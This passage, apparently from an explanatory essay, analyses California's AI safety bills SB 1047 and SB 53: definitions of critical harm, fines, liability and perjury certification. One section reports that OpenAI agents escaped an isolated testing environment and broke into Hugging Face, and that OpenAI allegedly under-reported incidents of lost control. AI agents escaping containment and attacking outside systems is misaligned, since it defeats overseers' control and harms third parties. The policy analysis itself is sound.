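It also added duties that the companies had not promised. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, the period Anthropic had wanted in SB 1047. ZwillGen explains that they must also send the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

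Wiener gave up a good deal in SB 53, which has no audit or shutdown requirement. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that the law dropped the ban on deploying dangerous models and concludes that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions." That is a little harsh, since companies must now follow the intentions they publish. A more practical weakness, described in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

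*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, gives a more favorable account of the law. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules while companies, which hold most of the technical knowledge, design their own precautions. It also concedes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

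SB 53's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from an isolated testing environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Wiener's office had listed major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model among the incidents that companies would have to report. But the state said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original bill.

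SB 1047 would at least have required OpenAI to be able to shut down the models, because that duty took effect before training began. But being able to shut down a model helps only if someone notices a problem, and the state alleges that OpenAI failed to monitor its experiments adequately. It also alleges that the company publicly disclosed only 27 incidents of lost control, then acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. OpenAI answered that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

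Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a second complaint, made in September 2026 by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group said that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 with its latest models. OpenAI had committed in writing to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and the group said it had not done so. This is an allegation rather than a court finding, but before SB 53 the same lapse would have broken only the company's own commitment.

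OpenAI's position had changed by then. It had opposed SB 53, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In August 2026, two years after telling Wiener to leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government, it asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards," Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

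Wiener still seeks agreements among the companies. After the hack, he and the lawmakers behind similar laws in New York and Illinois asked leading AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. This time they asked for independent verification, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

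## When could a developer have been sued, fined or jailed?

Under the bill the legislature passed, the attorney general could have sued a developer for any violation, even if no catastrophe had followed. Fines for breaking the safety duties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the harm could be far smaller than $500 million. Nobody could have gone to jail for violating the bill, because the August amendments had removed its only criminal penalty.

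### What counted as a critical harm

The $500 million figure comes from the definition of "critical harm" in the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The definition had four parts, and the figure appeared in only two of them:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
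- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

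A nerve agent that killed hundreds of people would have counted even if it damaged no property. The bill didn't define "mass casualties" and left courts to decide which other harms were comparable.

Until 3 July, the third part covered only serious or violent felonies. The later wording covered any crime in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so it could have applied to an AI agent that stole $500 million through fraud.

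The definition left out harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model. Wiener's *An Open Letter to the AI Community* illustrated the idea by contrasting asking an AI how to make a bomb, which a search engine can also answer, with using one to design a new biological weapon. The words "reasonably" and "ordinary person" were added late. The July text had excluded any publicly accessible information, which might have protected the developer of a model that pieced together a weapon recipe from dozens of obscure scientific papers. The final wording would have made that defense much weaker.

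The definition also covered a harm only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model caused or materially enabled it. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often have asked whether an attacker could have done the same damage anyway.

### Did there have to be a catastrophe first?

On 1 July, Wiener wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer's neglect was followed by a catastrophe. That was wrong about the version of the bill in print that day. It let the attorney general sue anyone who was violating it, and from 2026 a court could fine a developer for a violation that had harmed nobody. A court could order a developer to stop using a model or delete it only if there was some harm or an imminent threat, but one injury or one theft would have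 been enough.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis set out the harm condition and the fines separately, and recorded Wiener's commitment to keep working on the enforcement provisions. The California Legislature's 3 July text still allowed fines without harm. The enrolled bill more or less swapped the two conditions.

| Remedy | Text of 3 July | Enrolled bill |
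|---|---|---|
| Fine for breaking a safety duty | Any violation from 2026 | A violation from 2026 that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety |
| Court order to stop or change something | Only if the model had caused such harm or posed an imminent threat | Any violation |
| Order to shut down or delete a model | Listed, with the same condition | Not listed, but the court could grant any relief it thought appropriate |
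| Money damages, including punitive damages | Available | Available |

The August limit on what the attorney general could do before a catastrophe applied only to fines. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explained that a court could still step in early, for example by ordering a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability before selling further access to the model.

Wiener's May letter had been more accurate, since it mentioned civil penalties and orders blocking a model. It said such an order had to meet the "very high bar" of an imminent threat, which the final text no longer required. Wiener added that, in his experience, attorneys general use such powers sparingly and only against the worst offenders, because they have limited resources. The law might well have worked that way in practice, but nothing in the bill required attorneys general to be so selective.

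Suppose a developer guards a covered model so carelessly that thieves copy it and use it to steal $2 million from bank customers. Under the enrolled bill, the attorney general could have asked for a fine even though the loss is far below $500 million, because the developer broke its duty to set up reasonable cybersecurity and the violation led to a theft.

### What the $500 million figure did

The figure still limited liability, because it helped define the harms that developers had to guard against. SB 1047 set no general duty to prevent individual medical accidents, so if a chatbot gave a patient bad medical advice and the patient died, the death alone would not have shown a violation. The family would have had to sue under ordinary negligence law.

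Suppose a developer releases a model that can plan attacks on regional power grids, and installs no safeguards. The first attacker to use it blacks out only one town, causing $3 million of damage and the death of a hospital patient. That would fall far short of a critical harm, unless a court found it comparable to the harms the bill listed. But the developer violated the bill by ignoring the risk of a critical harm, and it could have been fined because the violation caused a death and property damage. The attorney general would have had to prove that the developer neglected that risk, but wouldn't have had to wait for a critical harm to occur.

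The figure mattered less for duties such as the yearly audit, which applied regardless of the test results. A developer that skipped its audit would have violated the bill even if its model was harmless. The attorney general could have asked a court to order the audit, but could have fined the developer only if skipping it had caused harm or created an imminent threat.

### How large the fines could be

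For a first violation, the maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at market prices. For any later violation it was 30%. If training had used $150 million of computing power, the limits would have been:

- **First violation:** 10% of $150 million, or $15 million
- **Each later violation:** 30% of $150 million, or $45 million

Three violations could therefore have cost the developer up to $105 million. The bill capped the total penalty for related violations by auditors and cloud companies at $10 million, but it did not cap the total for developers.

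The percentages originally applied to a larger sum. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) complained that fines were based on the whole cost of developing a model, excluding labor. On 5 June, the California Legislature amended the bill to count only the cost of computing power.

Wiener had called the penalties "extremely modest except in the case of repeated, flagrant, malicious behavior." The limit did triple after the first violation, but a later violation didn't have to be flagrant or malicious for the higher limit to apply. For comparison, $15 million is a tenth of what the developer in the example spent on computing, and about a thirtieth of the damage in a $500 million catastrophe. After a disaster on that scale, the developer could have owed much more in damages than in fines.

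If a company had punished an employee for telling the state about a danger, the attorney general could have sought California's Labor Code penalty for retaliating against whistleblowers, even if nobody had been hurt.

SB 53, by contrast, caps fines at $1 million per violation under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, but a company can be fined without harming anybody, for instance for failing to follow its own safety framework.

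### Could people already sue AI developers?

Wiener also answered complaints about liability by saying that people could already sue developers under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. He called SB 1047's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law" because the bill covered only the largest models and left enforcement of its safety duties to one official.

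Andreessen Horowitz replied in August that existing liability was more limited than Wiener had suggested. Most people use software under a contract with its developer, and the firm quoted *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision, on how contracts can bar negligence claims for "pure economic loss." That means losing money without injury or property damage. If a faulty AI model costs a retailer a week of online sales, for instance, the retailer will usually have to rely on its contract, which may well limit what the developer owes.

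This point is fair for ordinary commercial disputes but weaker against SB 1047. The bill was mainly about mass deaths and physical destruction, which are not pure economic loss. Most victims of an engineered pathogen would also have had no contract with the company whose model helped make it.

Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger objection to the bill's remedies. An ordinary negligence claim requires an injured person and, if it succeeds, usually ends in payment for the injury. Under the July text, the attorney general could seek a fine set as a percentage of a model's computing cost without identifying a victim, or ask a court to shut down or delete a model that had caused harm. The firm pointed out that a shutdown would also hurt startups that had built their products on the model. The final text answered part of the complaint by dropping the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion and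 tying fines to harm, but it still let the state go to court before anyone had been hurt.

Two other provisions would have made liability harder to avoid. One voided contract terms, including terms of service, that tried to waive liability for a violation or pass it on to customers. The other required courts to look past a company's corporate structure if affiliated companies had arranged themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and the arrangement would have made it harder to recover penalties or damages.

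Wiener was right that SB 1047's liability was narrower than tort law, in the sense that it limited who could sue and over which models. But the enrolled bill stated that its duties were cumulative and did not limit rights under other laws, so both the attorney general and the victims could have sued a developer that caused a catastrophe. The victims might also have found useful evidence in the developer's published safety plan and audit reports.

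Requiring those documents may have been the larger change. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator thezvi argued that the bill would mainly add transparency to current law. Under existing law, a plaintiff has to find out what a lab knew about its model and what the lab did in response. SB 1047 would have made the lab write much of that down beforehand.

### What courts have decided since

Courts have since shown that people can bring such cases, as Wiener said, but they have not settled how much care a developer owes. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the negligence claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. The companies and the family agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the developer had been careless.

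The same month as the Florida ruling, a Georgia court decided *Walters v. OpenAI* in the company's favor. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The court found, among other things, that Walters had not shown negligence. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. The court did not accept that releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes was negligent in itself.

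The Georgia ruling gives some support to Wiener's claim that reasonable care doesn't mean perfection. It also weakens the prediction that courts will make AI developers pay for every harm, however careful they were. But it is one trial court's decision about a false statement, and a court might expect much more of a developer whose model could help someone attack a power grid. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack could be more relevant, because it concerns a developer's control over its own models.

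### Could a wrong prediction have led to jail?

Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The warning concerned a certification that the bill required at the time. Within 30 days of releasing a covered model, and every year while it remained in use, the developer had to certify under penalty of perjury that it was complying with the bill. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the yearly certification.

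In that certification, the officer had to state the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, and assess the risk that the company's safety plan would fail to prevent them. Both required judgment, unlike simple facts such as whether the company had hired an auditor.

Wiener replied that only a deliberate lie is perjury, and he compared the certification to a tax return or a driver's license application.

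Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about deliberate conduct, but argued that the legal test was willfulness, which it described as being willing to commit the act and knowing the relevant facts. Its main concern was that officers would have to swear to statements about risk, deciding which risks to mention and how to describe them. They might fear prosecution if they left out a dire but improbable outcome. The firm expected lawyers to tell officers to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certifications less informative.

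Alder and Birch, the two imaginary companies whose models could give instructions for shutting down a power grid, illustrate the difference between perjury and an honest mistake. If Birch's chief technology officer swore that testing had found no dangerous abilities, knowing that it had, she would have committed perjury. If Alder's swore that its safeguards made a successful attack unlikely, and believed it, he would not have committed perjury even if attackers got through a month later.

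The difficult case lies between these two. Suppose that some of Alder's testers had told the officer that the safeguards were weak, others had disagreed, and he had certified that the risk was low. Prosecutors could not have convicted him just by showing that the pessimists turned out to be right. But an officer might still worry about how the testers' internal warnings would look to a jury after a disaster.

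California law gives that worry some basis. Section 125 of the Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that a person doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a knowingly false one. An officer who swore without qualification that a model was safe, without knowing whether it was, would have risked a perjury charge, although honest belief in a statement is a defense. He could have protected himself by describing what the tests covered and how uncertain the results were, which the state would also have wanted to know.

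The complaint was stronger in the spring, when a developer claiming the exemption for safe models had to swear to its reasons before training. CalChamber objected in April that the certainty this required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain." The requirement was dropped along with the exemption in June, but Andreessen Horowitz still complained in August that developers would have to swear to the risks of their products before putting them on the market. The July text required the first certification after release.

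The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, though a senior officer still had to sign a statement of compliance. The legislature also reworded the requirement so that the statement had to give "an assessment of" the nature and magnitude of possible harms, which made it clearer that the officer was offering a judgment.

Wiener was right that Y Combinator had misdescribed the crime, since no version of the bill would have sent anyone to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Andreessen Horowitz was right that the July text created criminal liability and required sworn statements about judgments on which honest experts could disagree. Removing the criminal penalty ended the dispute but left little punishment for an officer who deliberately lied to the state. If the lie caused no harm and created no imminent threat, the attorney general could have obtained a court order against the company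 but no fine for breaking the safety duties. In 2025, SB 53 partly filled that gap by allowing fines of up to $1 million for a company that makes a prohibited false statement about catastrophic risk.
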